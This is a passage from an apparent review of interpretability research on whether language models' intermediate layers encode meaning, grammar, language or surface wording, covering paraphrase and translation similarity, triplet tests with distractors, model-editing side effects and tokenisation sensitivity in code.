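Removing grammatical information improved retrieval in all three models, although it made paraphrases less similar by neighbour rank. The improvement is plausible because the paraphrases differ from their originals in grammar by design. But the two measures give opposite results on whether grammatical information helps to match paraphrases, and the retrieval figures come from single runs.

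The results support the view that models encode meaning at least partly linearly, since subtracting a single vector from a sentence's vector removes much of what it shares with its paraphrase. But a good deal remains. With DeepSeek-V3's vectors, the right paraphrase still ranked in the top three 66% of the time after the subtraction. In the central layers, the semantic and syntactic centroids together accounted for at most about 40% of the sentence vectors' squared length, after the overall average was subtracted. The rest may encode individual words, but Acevedo and colleagues think it more plausible that the centroids capture meaning and grammar incompletely.

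A semantic centroid also contains everything else that a sentence shares with its translations, including its topic. The centroid of "We must carefully observe the rules" may be close to that of "We must carefully rewrite the rules", but Acevedo and colleagues didn't test whether it is. They also didn't alter hidden states while the model was generating text, so the removal test can't show whether the model uses the centroid's direction to choose its words.

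### Gemma's early peak

The two smaller models in the table had broadly the same profile as DeepSeek-V3. Paraphrase similarity peaked in the inner layers, and removing the semantic centroid reduced the peak. The scores for syntax twins were also very similar across the three models.

But in Gemma3-12B, the similarity peaked much earlier and then dipped to its lowest value of any layer. Neither of the other models had such a dip. A researcher who picked Gemma's middle layer because the middle layer worked well in DeepSeek-V3 could therefore miss most of the similarity between paraphrases. Gemma also had the weakest retrieval, even at its best layer.

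All these results come from sentences of at most ten words, nearly all of them written by language models. In their earlier study of DeepSeek-V3, Acevedo and colleagues used longer sentences from novels, 40 to 80 tokens each, in English and six other European languages, with 1,000 to 3,000 pairs per language. Neighbours again matched best in a set of central layers, and neighbours in English tended to predict those in the other languages better than the reverse.

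### The semantic hub and later work on translations

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models map different kinds of input into one shared space. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which a hub in the brain connects the regions that handle separate senses. The hypothesis requires a text to be closer to its translation than to an unrelated text in the translation's language, which is the weakest of the three claims about closeness.

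One comparison used 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations, and versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The measure at each layer was the cosine similarity between the last-token states of a sentence and its translation, minus the average for non-matching sentences. The difference was positive and largest in the middle layers.

Arithmetic is a cleaner test, because two expressions can have the same value without sharing any numbers. Wu and colleagues found that "5+3" was more similar to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value. It was even more similar to "five plus three", which they note is expected because the embeddings of a numeral and its English word are already close.

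The shared space favors a model's dominant training language, if it has one. Wu and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies intermediate hidden states by the output matrix as if the model had to predict the next token at that layer. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word had a higher probability than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, had the opposite bias when it processed English. BLOOM has no dominant training language, and no language clearly prevailed in its middle layers.

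Later studies mostly find the same rise and fall across layers, but their numbers need careful interpretation. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) compared multiple-choice questions in English with versions in five other languages. In layers 6 to 55 of Qwen-3-32B, cosine similarity to English was near 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. In BLOOM 7.1B, it was 0.97 to 0.99 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi towards the last layer.

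These are raw cosines between averages over long prompts. Mitra and Kumar's formula implies that such averages can be almost parallel even for unrelated texts, so the 0.99 alone is weak evidence of shared content. The drop in the late layers is more informative because it suggests that the last layers convert shared content into a particular language. Tamo and colleagues found further support for this by retraining only the last layer of BLOOM and the last two of Qwen. Both models then answered in the requested language at least about 98% of the time, and the similarity in the middle layers barely changed.

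A better comparison sets shared meaning against shared language. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) does this with reasoning and mathematics questions in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. In both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the cosine similarity between last-token states for the same question in two languages rose to a plateau in the middle layers and then declined. For different questions in one language, it fell and then rose again. These opposite movements are good evidence that the middle layers represent the questions' meaning more strongly, because both curves would have risen if those layers had simply crowded all vectors into a narrow cone.

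Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for the part of the model that brings languages together, using 1,000 questions each in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. In LLaMA3-8B and Aya expanse-8B, English questions and their translations shared the most nearest neighbours in the middle layers. Even there, Japanese and Korean didn't fully converge with English.

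Tezuka and Inoue then scored individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks of the first 20 layers. Here, a neuron is a number inside the block that controls how much of a fixed vector the block adds to the hidden state. They gave the highest scores to neurons whose vectors moved hidden states towards the average position of English and the other language. Setting the top 1,000 neurons (about 0.2% of the total) to zero sharply reduced the gap in similarity between translations and non-matching pairs. Setting 1,000 random neurons from the same layers to zero had almost no effect.

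So the convergence depends on specific computations in the early and middle layers, and shared input tokens can't fully explain it. For Dutch and Italian, some of the gap remained. Tezuka and Inoue suggest this is because these languages are close to English, so their hidden states start out near the English ones.

Mixture-of-experts models also show signs of late divergence. Each layer in these models sends a token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called "experts". *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares how often Hebrew and English texts use each expert. Usage was least similar in the deepest layers of every model tested. The cosine similarity of expert usage, averaged over layers, was 0.724 in a Qwen model and 0.818 in a Nemotron model. This is only indirect evidence of how close the hidden states are, because two texts can use the same experts and still have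 quite different hidden states.

### Shared features in Claude

Almost all of this work uses models with published weights. An exception is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic's researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are private. They used a second network to break down the model's internal activity into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and then traced which features influenced the output.

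Claude received the same prompt in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". The parts of the computation labelled multilingual contained 27 features, 20 of which were active in all three languages. Only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three prompts, so a shared feature doesn't necessarily matter equally in each language.

Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. Claude then produced a suitable synonym in the prompt's language. This is stronger evidence than similarity because it shows that patterns found in one language can work in another. But the swap only began to work at about four times the new features' usual strength, and they applied it at six times, which pushed the model outside its normal range.

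To measure how often features are shared across languages, researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics. At each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and compared this ratio with the ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared more widely.

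Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, most noticeably between Chinese and English or French. Anthropic, in its summary of the research, says that sharing increases with model scale, but two models are weak evidence for a trend. English also kept a special role in Claude, where the shared features for "large" often acted more directly on English output words than on French or Chinese ones.

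### Why language remains visible at every layer

*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) seems to contradict the findings above. Martins and Dunn ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. They averaged each language's vectors to get a centroid and checked which centroid each sentence was closest to. In layers 1, 8 and 16, about 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to their own language's centroid. Martins and Dunn conclude that language organises every layer more than content does.

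The two sets of findings are compatible if each language shifts its sentences by a roughly constant amount. Suppose three sentences have the positions 1, 2 and 6 along a coordinate for meaning, and a second coordinate is 5 for Spanish and −5 for Portuguese:

| Sentence | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 5) | (1, −5) |
| Second | (2, 5) | (2, −5) |
| Third | (6, 5) | (6, −5) |

Every sentence is closest to the centroid of its own language, which is (3, 5) for Spanish and (3, −5) for Portuguese. Each is 10 units from its translation but at most 5 from any other sentence in its language. These distances group the sentences by language, but within each language, a sentence and its translation have the same neighbours in the same order.

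A centroid averages over thousands of sentences on different subjects, which cancels most of their content. The test by Martins and Dunn is therefore good evidence that a sentence's language can be recovered at every layer, but it doesn't measure how much content is there as well. Their model is also much smaller than most in the other studies. Even so, anyone searching for similar texts by raw distance has to account for the shift, because the nearest text may be nearest only because it is in the same language.

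The shift may last because each layer adds to the hidden state it receives. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) separates what a layer newly computes from what it carries forward from earlier layers. In Mistral-7B-v0.1 and OLMo-3-7B, the newly computed part was more similar between English and Romanian, and between English and Polish, than the full hidden states were. So the middle layers may compute much the same thing for both languages while the hidden states still contain information about the original language. The similarity to English was weaker for languages that are less common online.

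### Similarity without shared meaning

Some of the similarity between translations is present before a model is trained. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on English and Finnish text, then compared 2,000 news sentences with their translations using the cosine similarity of mean-pooled vectors. In all four models, the similarity rose quickly between layers 4 and 6, stayed high, and fell sharply after layer 22 of 24.

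The cosine similarities of translations and of random English–Finnish pairs followed the same familiar pattern across layers, because the middle layers had pushed all the vectors into a small region. Translations scored higher than random pairs, but they also did so in an untrained model, which can't have learned that a Finnish sentence means the same as an English one. Leino and Tiedemann suggest that the gap may come from tokens that both versions contain, such as names.

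Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis gave a clearer answer. It finds linear combinations of the coordinates in each language that correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs, then takes a weighted average of the correlations. It ignores any linear transformation that separates one language from the other. The score peaked at about 0.7 in the middle layers, well above the scores for the untrained model and for shuffled pairs. Training therefore creates some shared structure, although raw cosine couldn't establish this.

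The share of paired translations in the four models' training text ranged from none to 5%, and it had little or no effect on the final alignment. Models can evidently learn to represent two languages similarly without seeing sentences alongside their translations, which makes it less likely that the similarity comes from memorised pairs.

Even a trained model may rely on less than the full meaning, since a sentence and its translation share a topic, while random pairs usually don't. English paraphrases can also share words. The syntax twins that Acevedo and colleagues used can't control for shared words, because the twins have hardly any in common.

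The average similarity over thousands of paraphrase pairs can also be high even when many sentences are closer to a sentence with similar wording than to their own paraphrase. Tests with lexical distractors compare each sentence with both its paraphrase and a sentence that has similar wording but a different meaning, and the middle layers do poorly on them.

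## Tests that set shared words against shared meaning

The triplet test adds a lexical distractor to each pair of paraphrases. Language models do much worse on it than comparisons with random pairs would suggest. But at least one study found that paraphrases stayed closer to each other than to the distractors, and the results seem to differ mostly because some distractors were harder than others.

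### Scoring a triplet

Rizwan and colleagues scale each sentence vector to length 1 before they measure distances. A layer then succeeds on an anchor a, its paraphrase p and a distractor d if

dist(a, p) < min{dist(a, d), dist(p, d)}

The layer's success rate is the share of triplets that meet this condition. In one triplet, the anchor is "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor replaces "inside" in the anchor with "outside".

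Suppose the sentence vectors had only two coordinates, so each was a point on a circle of radius 1. Two points separated by an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. The table shows three ways the motorcycle sentences could lie on the circle.

| Positions of a, p and d | a to p | a to d | p to d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 40°, −30° | 0.68 | 0.52 | 1.15 | failure |
| 0°, 25°, −30° | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.92 | success |
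| 0°, 30°, 50° | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.35 | failure |

With the paraphrase at 40°, the anchor is closer to the sentence about parking outside than to its paraphrase. Moving the paraphrase to 25° fixes this. In the last row, the anchor is closest to its paraphrase, but the paraphrase is closest to the distractor. A search engine given the paraphrase as a query would return the distractor, which is a good reason to require both comparisons.

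If the three vectors were unrelated, each of the three pairs would be equally likely to be the closest, so the success rate would be about one third. A lower rate means the closest pair includes the distractor more often than it would by chance.

### Word-scrambled pairs

Data of this kind predates today's large models. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) compared "Flights from New York to Florida" with "Flights from Florida to New York", which has exactly the same words but a different meaning. Existing paraphrase collections had few such pairs. Of 400,000 question pairs from Quora, only about 1,000 had identical words in a different order, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A model trained on this data could therefore learn to treat shared words as shared meaning and still make few errors on it.

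To make harder pairs, Zhang and colleagues took sentences from Quora and Wikipedia and swapped words or phrases of the same type, such as two place names. They used a language model to pick the most fluent result. Most swaps changed the meaning, so they also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which almost always preserved the meaning. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed. The dataset has 108,463 pairs.

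After training on ordinary Quora pairs, BERT, a leading model of the time, scored over 90% on pairs of that kind but only 33% on the scrambled ones. About 31% of the scrambled pairs are paraphrases, so a model that answered "paraphrase" every time would have done almost as well. Adding about 12,000 scrambled pairs to the training data raised the score to 85%. A simpler model that ignores word order couldn't learn the task even with those examples.

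BERT could evidently represent the difference between the two flights once it was trained on examples that required it. But PAWS tests a classifier trained to label pairs, while the triplet test measures whether sentences are close in a model that hasn't been trained for the purpose. The paraphrases in PAWS also have high word overlap, whereas many newer triplets pair a heavily reworded paraphrase with a nearly identical distractor.

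### Overlap errors at every depth

Rizwan and colleagues ran the triplet test on every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each in a pretrained version and a version tuned to follow instructions. They also tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a KaLM model built on Gemma 3 12B. Both are embedding models, which developers train to place texts with similar meanings close together. The KaLM model was altered so that every position can also draw on later tokens.

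The triplets came from two datasets. CounterFact consists of unfinished factual statements, and its distractors ask for the same fact about someone or something else. The researchers used 5,000 statements, each with five paraphrases and five distractors, which gave 125,000 triplets. SugarCrepe++ has 4,752 triplets of image captions, which the researchers used without the images. Its distractors replace an object, an attribute or a relation, or swap two objects or attributes within the caption.

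| Dataset | Anchor | What the paraphrase changes | What the distractor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | "Justin Fleming was originally from" | "native to" replaces the last two words | the name becomes Andrew Durante, and "was" becomes "is" |
| SugarCrepe++, attribute replaced | "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" | the people become "individuals" who are "positioned close to" the table | "closed" replaces "open" |
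| SugarCrepe++, objects swapped | "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" | the looking comes first, and the holding moves into a "while" clause | "spoon" and "cupcake" trade places |

The success rates are plotted as curves without a table of values, but the trends are clear. In the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, distractors caused errors at every layer. With averaged hidden states, the success rate typically dipped around the middle layers, then recovered and levelled off. With the last token's state, it stayed flat or rose slowly over the same range. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, but they still often failed on SugarCrepe++.

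Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network. After that, the tuned models improved faster than the pretrained ones. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their reliance on wording during pretraining, because surface cues such as names help predict the next token, and that later tuning only partly corrects it. They also tested the tuned Gemma model with several different instructions in front of the CounterFact prompts. The curve for averaged states hardly changed, while the last-token curve varied more in the second half of the network.

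Averaged states generally did better than the last token's state, most clearly on CounterFact. The example in the table suggests why. Its anchor and paraphrase both begin "Justin Fleming was", so their hidden states at those positions are identical at every layer, and the average includes them. The anchor and distractor both end with the token "from", but the paraphrase does not. In this triplet the paraphrase shares more words with the anchor than the distractor does (three of five against two of five), so CounterFact isn't always a strict test of meaning against wording.

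The embedding models almost always succeeded on CounterFact, a task close to what their developers train them for. On SugarCrepe++ they did best when the distractor changed the main object. They struggled when it changed only a colour or size, a spatial relation, or who did what to whom. This looks like a finer-grained version of the shortcut that BERT learned from Quora. If most of the non-matching texts in training concern different things, a model can do well by checking which things a text mentions, without representing how those things are related. Rizwan and colleagues offer much the same explanation, but they didn't examine or change the training data to test it.

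The name they give these failures, "lexical influence", may be too narrow, because some of them may come from shared grammar. The distractor "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake" has the same words and grammar as its anchor, while the paraphrase changes the sentence structure. Acevedo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's representations of sentences with the same grammar stayed similar at every layer, even when the sentences shared hardly any words. Distractors that put the anchor's words in a different structure would help separate the effect of shared words from that of shared grammar.

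### Where the words are hardest to read

If overlap errors came from hidden states that simply preserve the input tokens, they should be most common where those tokens are easiest to recover. Rizwan and colleagues checked this with token-identity probes. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the hidden state h at a position:

z = Wh + b

The probe then compares z with every row of the model's embedding matrix by cosine similarity and turns the scores into probabilities. A good probe identifies the input token at that position. The training text came from Wikipedia, in sequences of 50 tokens.

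The probes identified tokens very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle. Their performance partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the output. So the layers with the most overlap errors are also the ones where tokens are hardest to read. Both results can hold because the probe can use whichever directions identify the token, while the triplet test uses all directions at once. Two sentences may be close because they share a structure or kinds of phrases, even if the exact words can no longer be identified with a linear probe.

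Meaning also seemed weaker in the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues scored sentence vectors from each layer on tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection of tests for text vectors. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity improved at first, fell or stalled in the middle layers, and recovered near the final layers. The best layers were usually among the last few, though not always the last. Reranking scores, which measure how well the vectors order a given list of candidates, stayed nearly flat. Clustering scores improved unevenly with depth.

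A separate test used probes on the hidden states of Gemma 3 12B to identify a word's sense in context, such as which meaning of "bank" a sentence uses. These probes also did worse in the middle layers and only partly recovered in later ones. The later layers may fall short of the early ones because the state at a word's position increasingly represents more than that word.

### Summary scores and edited facts

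Word overlap can mislead tools that rely on hidden states. Rizwan and colleagues tested two automatic metrics for summaries, BERTScore and BARTScore. BERTScore matches each token in one text with the token in the other whose hidden state is most similar by cosine similarity, then averages these similarities. BARTScore measures how probable a summary is under a model that generates text from a source.

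One test used 500 news articles, each with a human-written summary. For each article, a small GPT-5.2 model wrote a distractor that reused as many of the article's words as possible without conveying its subject or claims. BERTScore rated the distractor at least as high as the human-written summary in 64% of cases, and BARTScore did so in 20%.

| Metric | Distractor scored at least as high | Mean score, distractor | Mean score, real summary |
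|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 64% | 0.691 | 0.649 |
| BARTScore | 20% | −3.918 | −2.945 |

On average, BERTScore gave the wrong text a higher score than the right one, while BARTScore did the reverse. The BERTScore comparison was presumably with the articles, since the real summaries would have scored 1 if compared with themselves. That is an unusually hard setting, because the distractors were built from the articles' own words. Evaluators often use BERTScore to compare one summary with another instead. The result shows that a person can exploit the metric, but it is weaker evidence of how often the metric misjudges ordinary summaries. Neither metric uses a decoder-only model like those in the triplet tests, so the weakness isn't specific to such models.

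The second application was model editing. Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, a method that changes a weight matrix but removes any part of the change that would affect a chosen set of inputs. They then asked the model for facts that the edits should not have changed. One group of prompts reused the wording of the edited prompt with a different subject, and the other asked for the same unrelated facts in very different words. For an edit about where Justin Fleming was from, the first group might include "Andrew Durante was originally from" and the second "The birthplace of Andrew Durante is".

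The most probable next token changed for 56.6% of the similarly worded prompts and 49.3% of the differently worded ones. A newly inserted answer appeared among the 50 most probable tokens for 8.5% of the similarly worded prompts and 4.3% of the differently worded ones. The difference almost disappeared among the 20 most probable tokens (2.3% and 2.1%).

Similar wording does seem to make an edit affect answers to other prompts, but it can't account for most of these unwanted changes, since nearly half of the answers changed without it. The two groups of prompts may also differ in other ways. The model that wrote the dissimilar prompts had to follow a long list of restrictions, and the edited model may have been more or less certain of its answers to those prompts before any edit. Even so, checking an edit only with differently worded questions would underestimate its side effects.

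### A test that paraphrases passed

In *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result while building a different editing method, RILKE. They claim that hidden states reflect meaning more than wording. RILKE depends on this because it uses hidden states to decide which edit applies to a question.

RILKE leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each new piece of knowledge, it trains a small module that alters a hidden state in the middle of the network, and it stores the hidden state of the original question as a key. When a new question arrives, a router finds the stored key with the highest cosine similarity and applies its module if the similarity exceeds 0.9. If a paraphrase were closer to another question's key, the router would apply the wrong module.

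The researchers used the last token's state, at layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared paraphrases with "hard negatives", which they found by searching the dataset for the question with the highest Rouge-L score relative to each original. Rouge-L runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. One original asks about the notable achievements and contributions of Bae Geu-rin in the fashion industry:

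| Question compared with the original | Rouge-L | Similarity of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| What notable accomplishments and impacts has Bae Geu-rin made in the fashion world? | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| What are William Watson's notable achievements and contributions in the field of medicine? | 0.60 | 0.93 |

Over the whole dataset, the hard negatives had a mean Rouge-L of 0.61, compared with 0.51 for the paraphrases. The paraphrases were still much closer in Euclidean distance, and Liu and colleagues report a clear separation between the two distributions. The router sent over 93% of paraphrased questions to the right module and filtered out over 98% of irrelevant ones.

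RILKE also avoided much of the damage other editing methods caused. After 1,000 edits, the model edited with RILKE scored 0.622 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 0.633 for the original model. With AnyEdit, which protects existing knowledge in a similar way to AlphaEdit, the score fell to 0.218, about what random guessing among four answers would give. AnyEdit's drop makes it more likely that many of the changed answers in the AlphaEdit experiment reflect general damage from thousands of edits rather than similar wording.

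### Why the two results differ

The study of RILKE and the triplet tests seem to contradict each other, but they differ in several ways at once.

| | Triplet tests by Rizwan and colleagues | Hard negatives by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, two embedding models | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Layers | all | 15 of 32 |
| Sentence vector | mean and last token, scaled to length 1 | last token |
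| Distractors | another subject, or one detail of a caption | the most similarly worded other question in the dataset |
| Success | both comparisons hold within each triplet | paraphrase distances are lower across the dataset |

The choice of layer can't explain why the two studies disagree, because layer 15 is at 47% of the model's depth, within the 40% to 60% range where Rizwan and colleagues found the weakest results. Using the last-token vector shouldn't have helped either, since it usually did worse than averaging in the triplet tests. Scaling to length 1 probably matters little, because cosine similarity, which ignores length, also favours the paraphrase in the Bae Geu-rin example. Differences in model size and version could explain part of the gap, but both studies include a Llama 3 model tuned to follow instructions.

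The distractors are a better explanation. The William Watson question is about a different person in a different field, while the motorcycle distractor differs from its anchor only in the word "outside". The motorcycle anchor has a Rouge-L score of 0.88 with its distractor and 0.14 with its paraphrase. On average, the hard negatives scored only 0.10 higher than the paraphrases. With so small a gap, shared wording is much less likely to outweigh shared meaning.

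Rouge-L also counts every word equally. The paraphrase about fashion keeps the name "Bae Geu-rin", which distinguishes this question from almost every other in the dataset, while the words shared with the question about William Watson are common ones such as "notable" and "achievements". A model could therefore place the paraphrase closer by tracking the name and the field, with little understanding of the question. A harder negative would ask when Bae Geu-rin left the fashion industry, since the embedding models almost never failed when the subject changed but struggled when only a relation did.

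The success criterion also affects the results. Suppose three paraphrases are at distances 1, 2 and 6 from their anchors and the matching distractors are at 4, 5 and 5. The paraphrases are closer on average (3 against 4.7), but the third triplet fails because its paraphrase is farther away than its distractor. Liu and colleagues compared the distribution of paraphrases' distances from the original question with that of hard negatives. Their test leaves out the distance between a paraphrase and the hard negative, so it could miss a failure like the one in the last row of the circle example. However, the clear separation and the router's high accuracy limit how common such failures could be, so the criterion alone probably doesn't explain the conflicting results.

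The 0.9 threshold would still let through the question about William Watson, which has a similarity of 0.93. If RILKE had no stored key for that question and Bae Geu-rin's key were the closest, the router would apply an edit about fashion to a question about medicine. The 98% filtering figure covers irrelevant questions in general, most of which are presumably easier to reject.

### Are the middle layers the most semantic or the least?

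In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found the strongest sentence vectors in roughly the same layers where the triplet tests found the weakest. They scored every layer of several models on 32 MTEB tasks. The models included decoder-only transformers (Pythia and Llama 3) and other architectures (BERT and Mamba). Some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle.

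Skean and colleagues link this to compression, which they measure with prompt entropy. Put the hidden states of a prompt's tokens in the rows of a matrix Z and compute the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ. Dividing them by their sum gives shares μᵢ, and the entropy is

H = −Σ μᵢ log μᵢ

The entropy is high when the token states spread over many directions and low when a few dominate. In Pythia, it dropped sharply in the middle layers and then rose again. The proposed explanation is that those layers discard noise and keep the information that matters for meaning.

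But one token can cause such a drop. If five tokens have states of length 1, all at right angles to each other, each share is 1/5 and the entropy is log 5, or 1.61. If the first state becomes 100 times as long, its share rises to 0.9996 and the entropy falls to 0.004, although the other four states haven't changed.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found this in real models. In the middle layers, the state of the first token, usually a marker that opens every prompt, grew to thousands of times its earlier length, and the entropy fell at the same layers. They proved that the largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of that state, so a long enough first state forces the entropy down. When they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the marker in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5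 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

Low entropy is therefore poor evidence that the middle layers have condensed a text's meaning, since the marker is the same in every prompt. It is also poor evidence that they have lost that meaning, because Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip in performance in the KaLM embedding model, where entropy stayed roughly constant.

The long first state could also distort the triplet test. The formula of Rizwan and colleagues averages over all tokens, which would include the marker if the tokeniser adds one. Suppose the marker's state is (1000, 0) and every other token's state is (0, 1). After averaging and scaling, the eight-word anchor and distractor about the motorcycle both point along (1000, 8), while the six-word paraphrase points along (1000, 6). The paraphrase is farther from the anchor only because it is shorter. Without the marker, all three would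 point the same way.

This would fit the dip with averaged states and the recovery in late layers, where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the lengths even out. It can't be the whole explanation, because the probes for tokens and word senses, which use one position at a time, also did worse in the middle layers. Leaving the first token out of the average would be a simple way to measure the effect.

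The studies also used different mixes of tasks, which could affect their results. Skean and colleagues averaged over 32 tasks covering classification, clustering and reranking. That average could hide a dip in classification, because Rizwan and colleagues found no dip for clustering or reranking. Rizwan and colleagues also put more weight on retrieval and sentence similarity, where they did find a dip.

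The choice of models may matter just as much. Three of the models in the triplet study derive from Gemma 3, and Acevedo and colleagues found that paraphrase similarity dipped in the middle layers of Gemma3-12B but not in those of DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2-7B. The dip could therefore be partly peculiar to Gemma, although Llama 3.2 also did poorly in the middle layers. On the other side of the disagreement, Skean and colleagues did much of their detailed analysis on Pythia 410M, which is tiny by current standards. Small models alone can't explain the disagreement, though, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 tasks on larger decoder-only models and again found the best scores between 25% and 75% of the depth, 10% to 20% above those of early and late layers.

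Even for one model and one set of questions, the best layer depends on how researchers read the hidden states. On multiple-choice science questions, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each layer peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth and then declined. When they used the model's own output matrix instead, accuracy in the larger models stayed mostly flat until about 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose towards the end. A trained classifier can pick out useful directions and ignore the rest, but a distance includes them all, so a layer may contain the difference between "inside" and "outside" and still place the two sentences very close together.

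The middle layers may therefore be good at recognising a text's general subject but poor at separating sentences that differ in one detail. The high paraphrase scores in DeepSeek-V3 don't conflict with this, because Acevedo and colleagues included no distractors of this kind. This possibility doesn't resolve the disagreement over MTEB, where both sides used the same family of tasks but found different best layers. A direct comparison would run the triplets and the benchmark on the same models, with the same sentence vectors. Until then, a middle layer is a reasonable starting point for a search engine that only has to find texts on the right subject, but one that has to distinguish "open" from "closed" needs testing on such pairs.

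## Small edits of spelling, spacing and phrasing

Adding a single space can change the tokens a model receives for a word. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives an example from program code, where ".factorial" calls a function named "factorial". The tokeniser splits this string into ".factor" and "ial". With a space after the full stop, the tokens become "." and " factorial". Python and Java ignore the space, so both versions of the program do the same thing. But a model asked to translate the program into another programming language succeeded only with the space. Without it, the model named the function "comb" and later referred to it as "combin".

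Without the space, no single starting vector represents "factorial", so the layers must build the word from its pieces. This can happen only at "ial" or later, where attention can bring in information from ".factor" and the feed-forward blocks can add what the model has learned about factorials. If this works, the state at "ial" becomes similar to the one " factorial" would have had, and later positions can use it in the same way. Otherwise, the difference affects every later position that attends to the word. A misspelling such as "obsevre" is probably harder to correct, since its pieces don't spell the intended word.

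Repair seems to work fairly often. Li and colleagues cite research in which instruction-tuned models kept much of their performance on text split into single characters, though they did measurably worse than with the usual tokens.

### Code rewritten without changing what it does

Code is useful for testing surface edits because the programming language's grammar determines whether two versions are equivalent, whereas someone has to judge whether English paraphrases are.

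Li and colleagues wrote 24 rules for rewriting code. Six change the style of names, for example from "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst". The other eighteen add a space that doesn't change what the code does, such as between the brackets of "()". The researchers applied one rule at a time to 1,546 problems from eight benchmarks. The models had to fix a bug, translate between Java and Python, or describe a program in words and then write code from the description. Automatic tests checked whether the resulting code was correct.

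They tested three sizes each of Llama-3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, from 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. Besides accuracy, they measured sensitivity, the share of altered programs whose result flips between correct and incorrect. If a rule alters 100 programs, and a model newly fails on five and newly succeeds on five others, its accuracy is unchanged but its sensitivity is 10%.

Accuracy did not reflect most of the effect. Averaged over the nine models, no rule changed accuracy by more than 2.9 percentage points, and some rules slightly improved it. Sensitivity averaged 9.26% for the naming rules and 8.29% for the spacing rules. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the most accurate model, had an average sensitivity of 6.09% and a maximum of 60% under a single rule, though that rule may have altered only a few programs. Llama-3 8B had the largest drop in accuracy, from 43.15% to 34.88% on Java when every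 operator had a space after it. The same rule lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B by only 0.13 points.

Larger models were less sensitive to spacing. Across the model families, sensitivity ranged from 8.7% to 11.0% for the medium-sized models and from 5.7% to 8.5% for the largest. Size made no significant difference to sensitivity to naming rules.

The new tokens may matter, or the edited code may simply look unusual. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues checked whether a naming rule had changed the tokens in a name. Llama-3 splits "sortedLst" into "sorted", "L" and "st", but "sorted_lst" into "sorted" and "_lst". For other names, the tokens stay the same apart from spaces and underscores. In the three largest models, naming rules flipped about 11% of results when at least one name had new tokens and 7% to 8% when none did. This supports the token explanation, but long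 programs are more likely to contain an affected name and may be easier to disrupt for other reasons.

The rarity of the edited code also has some effect. On GitHub, "( )" is about a thousandth as common as "()", and adding this space was among the most disruptive edits. Adding a space after a full stop, as in ". factorial", was also among the most disruptive, even though the spaced version is 16% as common as the unspaced one in Java files and 38% as common in Python files. These percentages may overstate how often models have seen the spaced version in working code, because comments also have a full stop followed by a space and a word wherever one sentence follows another.

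### Hidden states before and after an edit

Li and colleagues compared hidden states in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. For each stretch of tokens that a rule had changed, they computed the cosine similarity between the last token's states before and after the edit at every layer.

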